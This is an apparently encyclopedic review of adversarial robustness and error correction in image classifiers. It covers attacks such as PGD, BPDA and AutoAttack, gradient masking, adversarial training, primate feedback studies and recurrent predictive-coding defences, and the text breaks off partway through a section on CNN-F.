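# Error Detection and Correction for Robust Machine Vision

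## How images mislead vision models, and where correction can be added

Error detection and correction for machine vision is the study of ways to detect when an image is likely to mislead a vision model, or to repair the image or the model's processing so that the answer is correct. Most of the research uses image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and return a score for each category on a fixed list. The category with the highest score is the answer. Most test results come from two collections of labelled photographs: CIFAR-10, which has ten categories and pictures only 32 pixels wide, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories and pictures that models usually take in at 224 by 224 pixels. The subject covers errors that come from the input. Hardware faults, such as a failing memory cell or a faulty chip, can also cause wrong answers, but engineers treat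 them with other methods, in a separate field.

### One photograph, two kinds of damage

A CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog reaches the network as 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, one for each of three colours at each of 1,024 pixels. Fog, sensor noise, motion blur and heavy compression change those numbers. Researchers call this natural corruption because nobody designed it to fool the model. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the same numbers that an attacker has computed to make the model give a wrong answer. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. On CIFAR-10 it is usually 8/255 of the full scale for each number, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and a person still sees a frog in the altered picture.

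Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. It is high for an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant classifiers, lists one at 94.78%. In *RobustBench*, the guide to the leaderboard's software, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report that the same network classified 74.4% of 1,000 images correctly under the heaviest of five grades of simulated fog. An attack within 8/255 lowers its accuracy to 0.00%, so the frog is not a special case. Natural corruption can also lower accuracy sharply. A standard ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, drops from 76.72% on clean ImageNet pictures to 39.48% on ImageNet-C, a version with simulated noise, blur, weather and compression.

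Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a category's score were a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers, with weights of equal size and mixed sign. If every number moves by 8 in a random direction, most of the moves cancel, and the score typically shifts by about √3,072, or 55, times the effect of a single move. If the attacker matches each direction to the sign of its weight, nothing cancels and the score shifts by 3,072 times that effect, even though each number still moves by only 8. Close to any one image, real networks behave enough like a weighted sum for this attack to work.

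Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, give the exact condition. For an image x with true label y, an attack succeeds if it finds a change δ such that

argmaxₖ fₖ(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ still within the legal brightness range.

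Here fₖ is the score for category k, and p determines how the size of δ is measured. With p = ∞, the most common choice, ‖δ‖ is the largest change at any pixel. With p = 2, it is the straight-line length of the whole change, and the usual CIFAR-10 budget is 0.5. A search can miss a δ that exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate this on 50 CIFAR-10 images and one fairly robust network. The network classifies 92% of the clean images correctly and 58% under a basic attack. Two better attacks, run in turn on the same network, lower the figure to 54% and then 52%. Only a mathematical proof gives a lower bound, called certified accuracy.

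### What an error-correcting code can promise

Communications engineers have dealt with corrupted data since the 1940s, and their theory provides a clear standard of comparison. A code permits only some strings of bits as valid words. The distance between two words is the number of positions where they differ, and the code's minimum distance d is the smallest distance between any two different valid words. If at most d − 1 bits flip, they cannot turn one valid word into another, so the receiver can detect the error. If at most (d − 1)/2 bits flip, the received string is still closer to the original than to any other valid word, so the receiver can also correct the error by choosing the nearest valid word.

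Richard Hamming's 7-bit code carries four message bits and three check bits. Its minimum distance is d = 3, so it can detect two errors or correct one. The check bits sit in positions 1, 2 and 4, and the message bits fill the rest. The first check requires an even number of ones in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, the second in 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third in 4, 5, 6 and 7. The message 1011 therefore becomes 0110011. If noise flips position 5, the first and third checks fail. The three checks are assigned the values 1, 2 and 4, and the values of the failed checks add up to the position of the error, which here is 1 + 4 = 5.

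If noise flips positions 5 and 6, the first and second checks fail, the sum is 3, and the receiver flips position 3, which was correct. The result, 0100101, passes every check and decodes to 0101. Three of the four message bits are now wrong, one of them because of the correction. If noise had flipped positions 3, 5 and 6 itself, no check would have failed. Of the 35 ways to flip three bits out of seven, 7 produce another valid word. Random three-bit noise therefore goes undetected one time in five, but someone who chooses which bits to flip can avoid detection every time.

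The rule about distance holds for chosen errors as well as random ones, but only up to its limit. Independent faults rarely exceed that limit, but an attacker can do so deliberately. Voting has the same weakness. Three classifiers that each err independently on 10% of images produce a wrong majority on at most 2.8%. But a single perturbation can push all three towards the same wrong category, and the vote then returns that category unanimously.

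Vision has a further handicap, which is that nobody designed the gap between frogs and cats. Natural images are full of redundancy, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, but no minimum distance comes with them, and a repair has no list of valid pictures to consult. (Some classifiers do spell out each category as a string of bits with a known distance, though an attacker can still try to push several bits at once.)

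### Where a mechanism can act

Designers can add correction before, inside, or after the model. Before the model, a component can restore the image, for instance by filtering it or by redrawing it with a generative model. The second method is called purification, and current versions mostly use diffusion models, which add noise to the image and then remove it. Inside the model, recurrent feedback lets later layers revise the output of earlier ones, and test-time adaptation adjusts the model's parameters or statistics to the images it receives in use. After the model produces an answer, a detector can reject the input, the system can take a vote over predictions for several altered copies of the image, or a reasoning model can re-examine the image.

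An attacker's task depends on where the correction is added. If the system restores the image, the perturbation must survive the restoration or exploit it. If the system uses feedback or adaptation, the perturbation must steer a whole sequence of computations. If it uses a detector, the perturbation must fool the classifier and evade the detector within a single budget.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues use the term adaptive test-time defences for methods that change the input or the model for each test image, whereas static models stay fixed after training. Adapting to each image seems to help the defender, but it also makes the defence harder to attack properly, so its robustness is harder to measure.

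### The attacker's tools

How strong an attack can be depends first on what the attacker knows. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) distinguishes black-box attacks, where the attacker knows nothing of the internals, from white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything about the classifier and its defence. Grey-box attacks lie between. Croce, Gowal and colleagues specify that a white-box attacker knows the classifier's weights, those of any auxiliary model, and the correction procedure, but not the state of the random number generator. Secrecy is a weak basis for claiming robustness, because an attacker without access can compute perturbations on a similar model and use them against the real one, which is called a transfer attack.

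The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker chooses a loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and computes how L would respond to a small change in each pixel. This set of slopes is the gradient. Each pixel then moves by a fixed step α in the direction that raises L. Any pixel that has strayed outside the budget, or outside the legal brightness range, goes back to the nearest permitted value, and the cycle repeats:

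xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y) )

The symbol Π stands for the return to the permitted range. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. A pixel can reach the edge of its range in four steps, which leaves six to reverse wrong moves.

PGD needs a usable gradient at every stage between the pixels and the model's answer. If a defence rounds each pixel to one of eight brightness levels before classification, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. In backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real defence forwards but replaces the rounding with a smooth function when computing the gradient. This is often the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The substitution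 works because a defence that cleans an image has to return something close to the original. Croce, Gowal and colleagues warn that the approximation can be weaker for procedures with many iterations, so withstanding BPDA alone is weak evidence that such a defence is robust.

If a defence adds fresh noise on every run, a gradient computed from one run is accurate only for that run's noise. Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses this by running the defence many times on the same image, averaging the gradients and taking one step along the average. The repeated runs add computing time. Lee and Kim took 20 samples for each of 200 PGD steps, which required 4,000 gradient computations per image.

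AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings so that different laboratories can compare their results. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, and one of these targets specific wrong categories. Fast Adaptive Boundary searches for the smallest change that moves an image into another category. Square Attack uses no gradients; it tries changes in random square patches and keeps those that raise the error. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

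AutoAttack's combination of attacks finds errors that a long PGD run misses. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four robust ImageNet models whose accuracy is 1.6 to 4.3 points higher under 100-step PGD than under AutoAttack. Reducing the amount of testing also raises scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a reduced AutoAttack on a quarter of the CIFAR test images and reported accuracies about half a point above the leaderboard's. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), nearly all models without adversarial training fall below 10% accuracy under the full AutoAttack. The same paper reports a complaint that AutoAttack alters images so much that the changes are easy to detect. If that is right, catching AutoAttack images is an easy test for a detector.

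AutoAttack's fixed settings are also a weakness, because none of its attacks target a detector's alarm or a restoration step. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the particular defence, builds a loss that covers all its parts, and chooses tools to suit it. There is no standard procedure, so the result depends on the attacker's skill and patience. RobustBench avoids this difficulty by admitting only defences with non-zero gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop. Huang and colleagues explain that the exclusions exist because adaptive attacks have often broken defences with randomness or loops. Croce, Gowal and colleagues object that the restrictions may hold back useful designs. Many mechanisms that correct errors at test time therefore cannot enter the main leaderboard, and the robustness figure for each is only as reliable as the attack its evaluators devised.

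### Gradient masking

Evaluating the rounding defence with PGD gives a misleading result. The attack fails, so robust accuracy looks high, but all the harmful perturbations still exist. This problem is called gradient masking, where a defence hides the direction an attacker needs without making the model any less vulnerable.

One example of gradient masking is k-Winners-Take-All, a 2020 design that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so the output jumps as the image changes smoothly. Its CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench lists 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.40% after further runs, including 30 restarts of the gradient-free Square Attack. A separate adaptive evaluation reduced the accuracy of another model with the same mechanism to 0.16%. Evaluators can reasonably suspect masking when a gradient-free attack succeeds where gradient attacks struggle, because gradient attacks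 have more information and should do better.

Masking can also inflate a good model's score by a point or two. MeanSparse is an operator that damps small variations in a trained network's internal features. When added to the leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 network, it seemed to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. PGD with BPDA then lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the network's score without MeanSparse. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) relies on AutoAttack figures alone and still gives 75.28% as the top CIFAR-10 score. Its corresponding ImageNet entry is 62.12%, against a best-known value of 58.92%.

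### Adversarial training, the baseline to beat

The usual defence corrects nothing at test time. Adversarial training changes the model beforehand, by solving

min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L( f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ )

where θ stands for the model's weights and i runs over the training images. The inner maximum is an attack, normally a few steps of PGD on each image. The outer minimum is ordinary training, carried out on the attacked images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite an estimate that this takes 3 to 30 times as long as training a non-robust network. Once training is over, the model answers as fast as any other of its size, and a mechanism that adds work for every image has to justify itself against that.

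The 2018 network that made the method standard scores 44.04% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Much of the later gain came from more data. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training images generated by a diffusion model. Their network's accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85% with only real images and 73.77% when 90% of the images were generated. Their largest model, trained for much longer, has the highest robust accuracy on record for CIFAR-10, at 74.97%, with 95.76% clean accuracy. RobustBench does not list this model, and its top entry has 73.71% robust accuracy.

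On ImageNet, where the usual perturbation limit is 4/255, the record accuracy under attack is 71.0%. Wang and colleagues reached it with a billion-parameter model trained on more than a billion web images. To reduce computation, they trained mostly on small pictures with one-step attacks, then switched to full-size pictures and three-step attacks for a short final stage. The best entry in RobustBench's ImageNet table scores 59.68%, so scale alone seems to have added about eleven points. Differences of two or three points mean much less, since the same Swin-L transformer scores 59.56% in that table and 62.3% on the 1,000-image sample that Reznik and colleagues used.

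Other mechanisms could still improve on these scores. An attack that a person would hardly notice still causes errors on roughly a quarter of CIFAR-10 images. Robust models also lose accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared them with undefended models of the same or a similar architecture and found average deficits of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet. Protection against one kind of damage can also increase vulnerability to another. In the fog test, the ordinary network kept 74.4% accuracy, while three adversarially trained networks scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues add that adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10 on average across all types of corruption, so fog is an unfavourable case.

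Robustness within a budget does not make a network classify as people do, either. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two categories. Each of the four models involved matched the human choice about half the time, partly because exactly one of two disagreeing models can match any given answer. A better test used 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants in 67.3% of cases, while participants agreed with one another in 81.3%. Adversarial training has so far given models only some of what people rely on to classify such pictures.

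## Studies of feedback in human and animal vision

People can usually recognise objects in pictures that a classifier gets wrong, and many researchers have looked for the reason in the brain's wiring. In monkeys and humans, object recognition depends on the ventral stream, a chain of areas that runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, where the pattern of activity across neurons indicates which object is in view. An ordinary classifier is feedforward, meaning that signals pass through its layers once, from pixels to answer. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* explains that every feedforward connection in the ventral stream has one or more non-feedforward connections alongside it. Some of these carry feedback from a later area to an earlier one, and others link neurons within an area. Neuroscientists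 call both kinds recurrent, and most experiments cannot separate them.

### Why feedback might correct errors

Wyatte, Curran and O'Reilly (2012), in *The Limits of Feedforward Vision*, explain how feedback could help the brain recognise objects that are partly hidden or low in contrast. The first signals to reach IT cortex from such objects are weak and fit several candidates. Feedback from IT can strengthen the responses in V2 and V4 that fit the best candidate. V2 and V4 then send a stronger signal back to IT, and activity for the other candidates dies down. Earlier recordings from motion-processing areas suggested that this could happen fast enough, since feedback there strengthened responses within about 10 milliseconds of their start. Wyatte and colleagues also ran a computer model of the ventral stream on half-hidden objects. Activity in the simulated IT cortex gradually approached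 the pattern for the whole object. Without the feedback connections, activity levelled off early and the model could fail to categorise the object correctly.

In predictive coding, feedback carries each area's prediction of the activity in the area below, and only the difference between the prediction and the actual signal travels upwards. Wyatte and colleagues objected that, under this theory, a damaged image should cause more activity than a clear one because it fits stored memories badly, whereas recordings showed less.

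In both accounts, the correction relies on what the brain already expects to see. That should help with a half-hidden car, but it is less clear that it would help against an adversarial perturbation. If the first pass favours the wrong category, feedback that strengthens the leading candidate could entrench the mistake.

### Images that the brain resolves late

Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, searched for images that are easy for primates but hard for AlexNet, an early feedforward classifier with eight layers, because they expected feedback to matter most for such images. Their 1,320 images showed ten kinds of object, many of them partly hidden or against cluttered backgrounds. Two monkeys saw each image for 100 ms and then chose between two objects with an eye movement. Eighty-eight people did the same task online. The researchers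 measured accuracy as d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as the viewer tells the objects apart more reliably. Primates scored at least 1.5 higher than AlexNet on 266 "challenge" images and within 0.4 of it on 149 "control" images.

The team then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT cortex. For every 10-ms slice of activity, they trained a simple classifier to identify the object from the recordings, and they noted when its accuracy first matched the monkeys'. Measured from when the image appeared, the median time was 115 ms for control images and 145 ms for challenge images. Reaction times to challenge images were delayed by less, about 12 ms in monkeys and 25 ms in people.

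Kar and colleagues tested several mundane explanations for the 30 ms gap. IT neurons' responses to the two sets of images began within 0.2 ms of each other, so slow transmission from the eye does not explain the gap. After the researchers evened out basic properties such as brightness across the images, a gap of about 24 ms remained. A similar gap appeared when the monkeys only looked at the images, and in older data from two monkeys that had never learned the task.

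AlexNet's features accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in IT activity between 90 and 110 ms, but for less than 20% later on, when the objects in many challenge images became identifiable from that activity. A small recurrent network predicted the late responses better than eight-layer feedforward networks did, which fits the idea that a feedforward pass produces the early response and recurrent circuits shape the late one. However, feedforward networks with more than 20 layers also predicted the late responses better than the eight-layer networks, and Kar and colleagues suggest that extra layers and recurrence provide equivalent processing. For an engineer, the recordings are evidence that some images need more processing, which could come from feedback or from other sources such as extra layers.

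The recordings also weaken the objection to predictive coding. Around 150 ms, firing rates were 17% higher for challenge images than for control images. An error signal would produce this increase, but so would extra excitation from feedback. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* also reports activity consistent with hierarchical error signals.

### Interrupting recognition with a mask

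To test whether the late activity seen in recordings matters, experimenters try to interrupt it. In backward masking, a meaningless pattern replaces the image after a short time. Researchers usually assume that the mask spares the first feedforward pass but disrupts the recurrent processing that would have followed. When Kar and colleagues masked images after 67 ms, the monkeys' d′ was 0.81 lower on challenge images than on control images. When the monkeys viewed the images for 267 ms before the mask, the difference disappeared.

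Wyatte and colleagues analysed results from 16 people who sorted pictures into six categories, such as cannon, fish and key. Each picture appeared for 100 ms, and on some trials a mask immediately followed it. In one condition, soft grey blobs hid much of the object, and in another, the contrast was a quarter of normal. The mask lowered accuracy even for fairly clear pictures, but it lowered accuracy more for degraded ones. Dividing the reported t statistics by the square root of the number of participants gives a standardised effect size for this extra drop, which is moderate for partly hidden objects (0.58) and large for faint ones (1.43).

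Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond core object recognition*, timed object recognition in 15 people with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They showed camels, deer, cars and motorcycles for 34 ms, with black circles covering none, 60% or 80% of the object. Using the MEG signals, a classifier could first tell whole objects apart at 79 ms, and its accuracy peaked at 139 ms. With 60% of the object covered, those times rose to 123 and 199 ms. The delay is in line with other work, for which *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* gives a range of 50 to 100 ms. A mask removed the late peak for covered objects and, in a separate test, made 16 people worse at naming them, but it had no significant effect on whole objects. At 80% coverage the classifier could not tell the objects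 apart, although people still beat chance, so the brain was using information that the recordings missed.

Masking also has a feedforward explanation, in which the mask's signal travels along a faster channel than the image's, catches up with it and suppresses it. Rajaei and colleagues reject this because the mask did not impair recognition of whole objects. Wyatte and colleagues think it unlikely, but concede that they did not design their experiment to rule it out. A weak signal may be easier to suppress than a strong one, in which case masking would impair recognition of partly hidden and faint objects most, even in a brain without feedback.

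### Adversarial images in a brief view

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people adversarially altered pictures. Since nobody can compute a gradient through a brain, they relied on transfer, computing each perturbation to fool ten networks at once. Most of the computation ran through an added first layer that imitates how the eye blurs things away from the centre of gaze. The perturbation limit was 32/255, eight times the usual ImageNet limit and large enough to see on the screen. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 ms, followed by ten masks over the next 200 ms, and the viewer chose between two categories such as cat and dog.

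To control for the possibility that a visible pattern lowers accuracy just by degrading the image, Elsayed and colleagues also tested the same perturbation flipped upside down. The upright version fooled two further networks 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped one changed fewer than 1.5% of their classifications. People also made more mistakes with the upright version. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 participants were less accurate with it than with the flipped one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and number of participants, and puts the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points (a standardised effect of 0.66).

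In another test, viewers had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attacker's category more often than chance. Poor picture quality cannot explain this result, because it would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

There is much less evidence about longer viewing. Elsayed and colleagues report that the perturbations generally do not fool people who have unlimited time, but their figure comes from an email survey of 13 participants about one picture of a spider. They suggest that feedback and connections within areas may correct the error, given time. Alternatively, people with unlimited time may remain just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that nobody can find by attacking feedforward networks.

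A simpler possibility is that accuracy improves with viewing time because a longer view supplies more information, rather than because a circuit in the brain corrects errors. A 250 ms view supplies about four times as much evidence from the eye as a 63 ms view, so if that evidence is noisy, averaging it would halve the noise. A longer view also gives the eyes time to move.

### When people have more time

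If later processing removed the error, unlimited viewing should have closed the gap between the upright and flipped perturbations. In an untimed version of the cat and dog test, Veerabadran and colleagues found error rates of 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. This 4.6-point gap is within the range they measured for brief views. They acknowledge that the upright perturbation may have hidden details that distinguish cats from dogs.

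Their other experiments used much smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255. About 390 people in each experiment saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and said which looked more like, for example, a cat. In one experiment the photograph showed something else, and one copy carried a perturbation towards "cat" while the other carried the mirror image of that perturbation. People chose the copy perturbed towards "cat" 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. This bias was small but reliable, and it grew with the size of the perturbation. Because the task forced a choice between two nearly identical pictures, it could reveal an influence far too weak to make anyone call the object a cat.

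Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, changed what people called the object in a picture. They computed perturbations on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, with an L2 norm of at most 30. This is about 20 of the 255 brightness levels if spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in each picture. Viewers saw each picture for 200 ms, with no mask, and chose one of nine animals. About 90% of their answers no longer matched the original photograph. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, 60% of answers named it, compared with 11% expected by chance. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 ms made little difference.

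Eight tenths of a second is ample time for feedback, but viewers given that long did not return to the original answer. There may have been no error to correct, though, because a change that makes most people see a cat may have turned the picture into a picture of a cat. Elsayed and colleagues used the judgement of people with unlimited time to decide what a picture really shows, and by that rule such people can never be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that tests of untimed viewers will need a better standard.

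Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often anticipate the labels machines give to adversarial images. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people's choices and machines' labels was weak, and close to chance after controlling for the choice of images and the answer options. Even strong agreement would be little evidence about human errors, because a person can predict the machine's label without seeing the object that way, as *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) points out.

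### A predictive-coding network compared with brain recordings

Another way to look for feedback is to build it into a network and check whether the network then resembles the brain more closely. In *Predictive Coding inspired convolutional networks can capture the neural dynamics*, Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2026) added predictive coding to VGG16, a standard feedforward classifier. Each of five stages repeatedly updates its activity by combining input from the stage below, its own previous state, a prediction from the stage above and a correction that reduces its prediction error. They compared the network with electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, made with scalp electrodes, from 34 people who viewed 121 challenge and 121 control images. The thresholds for the two sets were the same as in the monkey study.

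After ten rounds of updating, activity in the first three stages predicted the EEG signals better than the plain VGG16 did. Between about 170 and 220 ms, the fit was closer for challenge images than for control images. Giving more weight to feedback from later stages increased the improvement over VGG16, which suggests that repetition alone did not cause it. The last two stages improved little or got worse. Guo and colleagues call the effects moderate and note that the image set was small. They compared the network only with VGG16, so a much deeper feedforward network might have matched the recordings equally well, as deeper networks did for the monkeys' late responses. They did not test the network against adversarial attacks.

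### From late activity to a defence

A correlation between difficult images and late activity does not identify the circuit responsible. Kar and colleagues list several candidates, including feedback from IT to earlier areas, input from the prefrontal cortex, connections within IT and loops through deeper parts of the brain, and they call for experiments that suppress each separately. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* combines EEG and brain scans to narrow down the location in humans, and concludes that recurrence alters early visual cortex first and object-selective cortex afterwards.

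Kar and DiCarlo carried out one of the missing experiments by inactivating part of the prefrontal cortex in monkeys, as *Towards a more general understanding of the algorithmic utility of recurrent connections* describes. The monkeys' performance fell sharply on images that IT cortex resolves late and hardly at all on those it resolves early. This is much stronger causal evidence than timing or masking can provide. But the experiment used images that are hard to recognise, and a circuit that helps with those may not help against a perturbation computed to defeat it.

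The human experiments cannot settle that question because, as Gaziv and colleagues note, nobody can carry out a white-box attack on the human visual system. Researchers have tested people only with perturbations computed on other systems, whereas a machine must also withstand perturbations computed on itself. An attacker who has the weights of a recurrent network can unroll its repeated layers into a deep feedforward network and run PGD through all of it. Engineers have built artificial networks with feedback and have also borrowed from a model of the fly's visual system, but attackers can still adapt their attacks to any of these designs, despite the likeness to biology.

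## Experiments on networks with recurrent feedback

Engineers can switch off the feedback in an artificial network, leave the rest in place and compare the results. Researchers have mostly made this comparison on noisy images. Some have also tested their networks against attacks, but usually weak ones.

### Predictive coding as an update rule

Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, added predictive coding to two classifiers already trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They divided VGG16 into five stages and EfficientNetB0 into eight, and kept the original weights. Each stage received a feedback layer that reconstructs the activity of the stage below it or, for the first stage, the image. They trained the feedback layers on clean images, without labels, to minimize the reconstruction error after a single pass.

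An image first goes through the network in the normal way, which gives exactly the original network's answer. The stages then update one after another, from the lowest to the highest, and the cycle repeats. The rule for stage n is

eₙ(t+1) = βₙ · Fₙ(eₙ₋₁(t+1)) + λₙ · dₙ(t) + (1 − βₙ − λₙ) · eₙ(t) − αₙ · ∇εₙ₋₁(t)

Here eₙ is the activity of stage n, and e₀ is the image, which never changes. Fₙ is the original feedforward computation, dₙ is the prediction that the stage above makes of eₙ, and εₙ₋₁ is the mean squared error of stage n's prediction of the stage below.

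The first term is feedforward, and carries what the stage would compute from its current input. The second is feedback, which pulls the activity towards the prediction from above. The third is memory, which retains part of the previous activity. The last is error correction, which changes the stage's activity in the direction that lowers the reconstruction error. It uses a gradient, as PGD does, but PGD changes the pixels. Rao and Ballard's original theory of predictive coding has no feedforward term. Choksi and colleagues added one because it made training more stable.

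A single unit in the first stage is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that noise has raised a pixel from 5 to 6, that the feedforward and feedback weights between pixel and unit are both 1, and that the stage above predicts 5. (In a real network this prediction would change at every step, but here it stays at 5.) After the first pass the unit's activity is 6. It reconstructs the pixel as 6, so the error is zero. With the settings from the main experiments, β = 0.8, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the first step gives

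0.8 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 6 − 0.01 × 0 = 5.9

The unit now reconstructs the pixel as 5.9. The squared error is 0.01, and its slope is −2 × (6 − 5.9) = −0.2. The second step gives

0.8 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 5.9 − 0.01 × (−0.2) = 5.892

Further steps barely change the value, which settles at 5.891, so the unit removes about a ninth of the noise. The feedforward term keeps reintroducing the noisy pixel. The error-correction term also slightly hinders the repair, because its target is the noisy pixel and the clean one isn't available to the unit. If β and λ are both 0.3, the two steps give 5.7 and 5.586, and about half of the noise eventually disappears.

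Stronger feedback also increases the influence of a wrong prediction. If an attack has made the stage above predict 8, the first step under the original settings moves the unit from 6 to 6.2, further from the clean value.

### Results on noise

After 15 steps, feedback had improved accuracy on the noisiest ImageNet pictures and lowered it on clean ones:

| Gaussian noise (σ) | VGG16, no steps | VGG16, 15 steps | EfficientNetB0, no steps | EfficientNetB0, 15 steps |
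|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.63% | 71.47% | 77.29% | 75.35% |
| 0.50 | 35.61% | 38.59% | 57.66% | 56.24% |
| 0.75 | 16.69% | 18.46% | 37.11% | 41.05% |
| 1.00 | 5.59% | 7.05% | 17.03% | 23.59% |

EfficientNetB0 gained 6.6 points under the heaviest noise but lost accuracy at σ = 0.50, where more than half of its answers were still correct. Choksi and colleagues also measured the distance between each network's reconstruction of a noisy picture and the clean original. At σ = 1.00, the 15 steps reduced this distance by 6% for VGG16 and by less than 1% for EfficientNetB0. The feedback layers had trained only on clean pictures and still brought the reconstructions closer to the originals, but they fell far short of restoring the images.

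On ImageNet-C, which here covered 19 types of corruption, feedback with the original settings reduced errors on several kinds of additive noise but did not improve the overall score. Choksi and colleagues then tuned the settings on pictures with Gaussian noise, and the overall score improved for both networks. Most of the 19 types are not additive noise, so part of the benefit carried over to types of corruption not used in the tuning. The tuned feedback was usually weak, with λ at 0.11 or less in seven of EfficientNetB0's eight stages. With ResNets, feedback helped when the settings suited one type of noise, but the researchers struggled to find settings that worked for all types.

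Alamia, Mozafari and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of feedback in image recognition under noise*, studied the choice of settings directly. They used an optimiser to set the weights of the terms in three networks of different depths, using noisy versions of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. As the noise increased, the optimiser gave more weight to the predictions from above, and in the deeper networks it did so mainly in the lower layers. This is what the scalar example would suggest, since noisier pixels make the feedforward term less reliable. When a camera is in use, however, the noise level is unknown, so the system would have to estimate it and adjust the feedback, or accept one compromise for all conditions.

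Judging gains of a few points also requires a fair baseline. In 2018, Wen and colleagues published a predictive-coding network whose accuracy rose from about 60% without feedback to more than 70% with it. When Choksi and colleagues re-examined the network, small changes to the learning-rate schedule brought the version without feedback to 70%, and extra normalisation layers brought it to an average of 72%, level with the recurrent network. The recurrent network also performed at chance level in its early steps, and its total reconstruction error grew with each step, whereas predictive coding should reduce it.

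### Targeted attacks on Predify

For the adversarial tests, Choksi and colleagues selected 1,000 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly at every step. Each attack tried to make the network assign an image to a specific wrong category. The researchers used two gradient attacks, PGD and a close variant that starts from the unaltered image. They also ran HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's predictions, on 100 images and only with EfficientNetB0.

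On average, attacks on a network succeeded less often as the number of steps increased from zero. The effect was small. A slightly larger perturbation restored the attacker's success rate, and at some perturbation sizes the trend reversed. Choksi and colleagues say the networks remain far from the best defences, and attribute this to avoiding adversarial training and not tuning the settings for each attack.

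The design of the test favoured feedback. It used only pictures that stay correct at every step, which excludes those on which feedback introduces an error, and for EfficientNetB0 the steps lowered clean accuracy by two points. The attacks also had to reach a particular category, so they fail more often than attacks that can stop at any wrong answer, the criterion used for robust accuracy. Each extra step also lengthens the computation that the gradient passes through, so some attacks may have failed because the search was harder. HopSkipJump avoids that problem because it needs no gradients, but on 100 pictures a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points.

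### A network that seeks agreement with itself

*Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (Huang, Gornet and colleagues, 2020) uses feedback to check an answer by generating what the network should have seen if the answer were right. The network, CNN-F, has three quantities. The features h are the activity after the first few layers, and the label y is the answer. The hidden variables z are on-off switches that record details an ordinary classifier discards, such as which position in a small patch had the largest value. Without z, the network could not generate anything as detailed as the features from the label.

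The three are self-consistent when each is the most probable value given the other two:

y = argmax p(y | h, z),  h = argmax p(h | y, z),  z = argmax p(z | h, y)

CNN-F looks for such a combination by taking turns. An ordinary forward pass gives provisional scores for the labels and provisional switches. A feedback path then runs through the layers in reverse, from the label scores down to the features, and lets activity through only where a switch is on. The network moves its features part of the way towards the generated ones:

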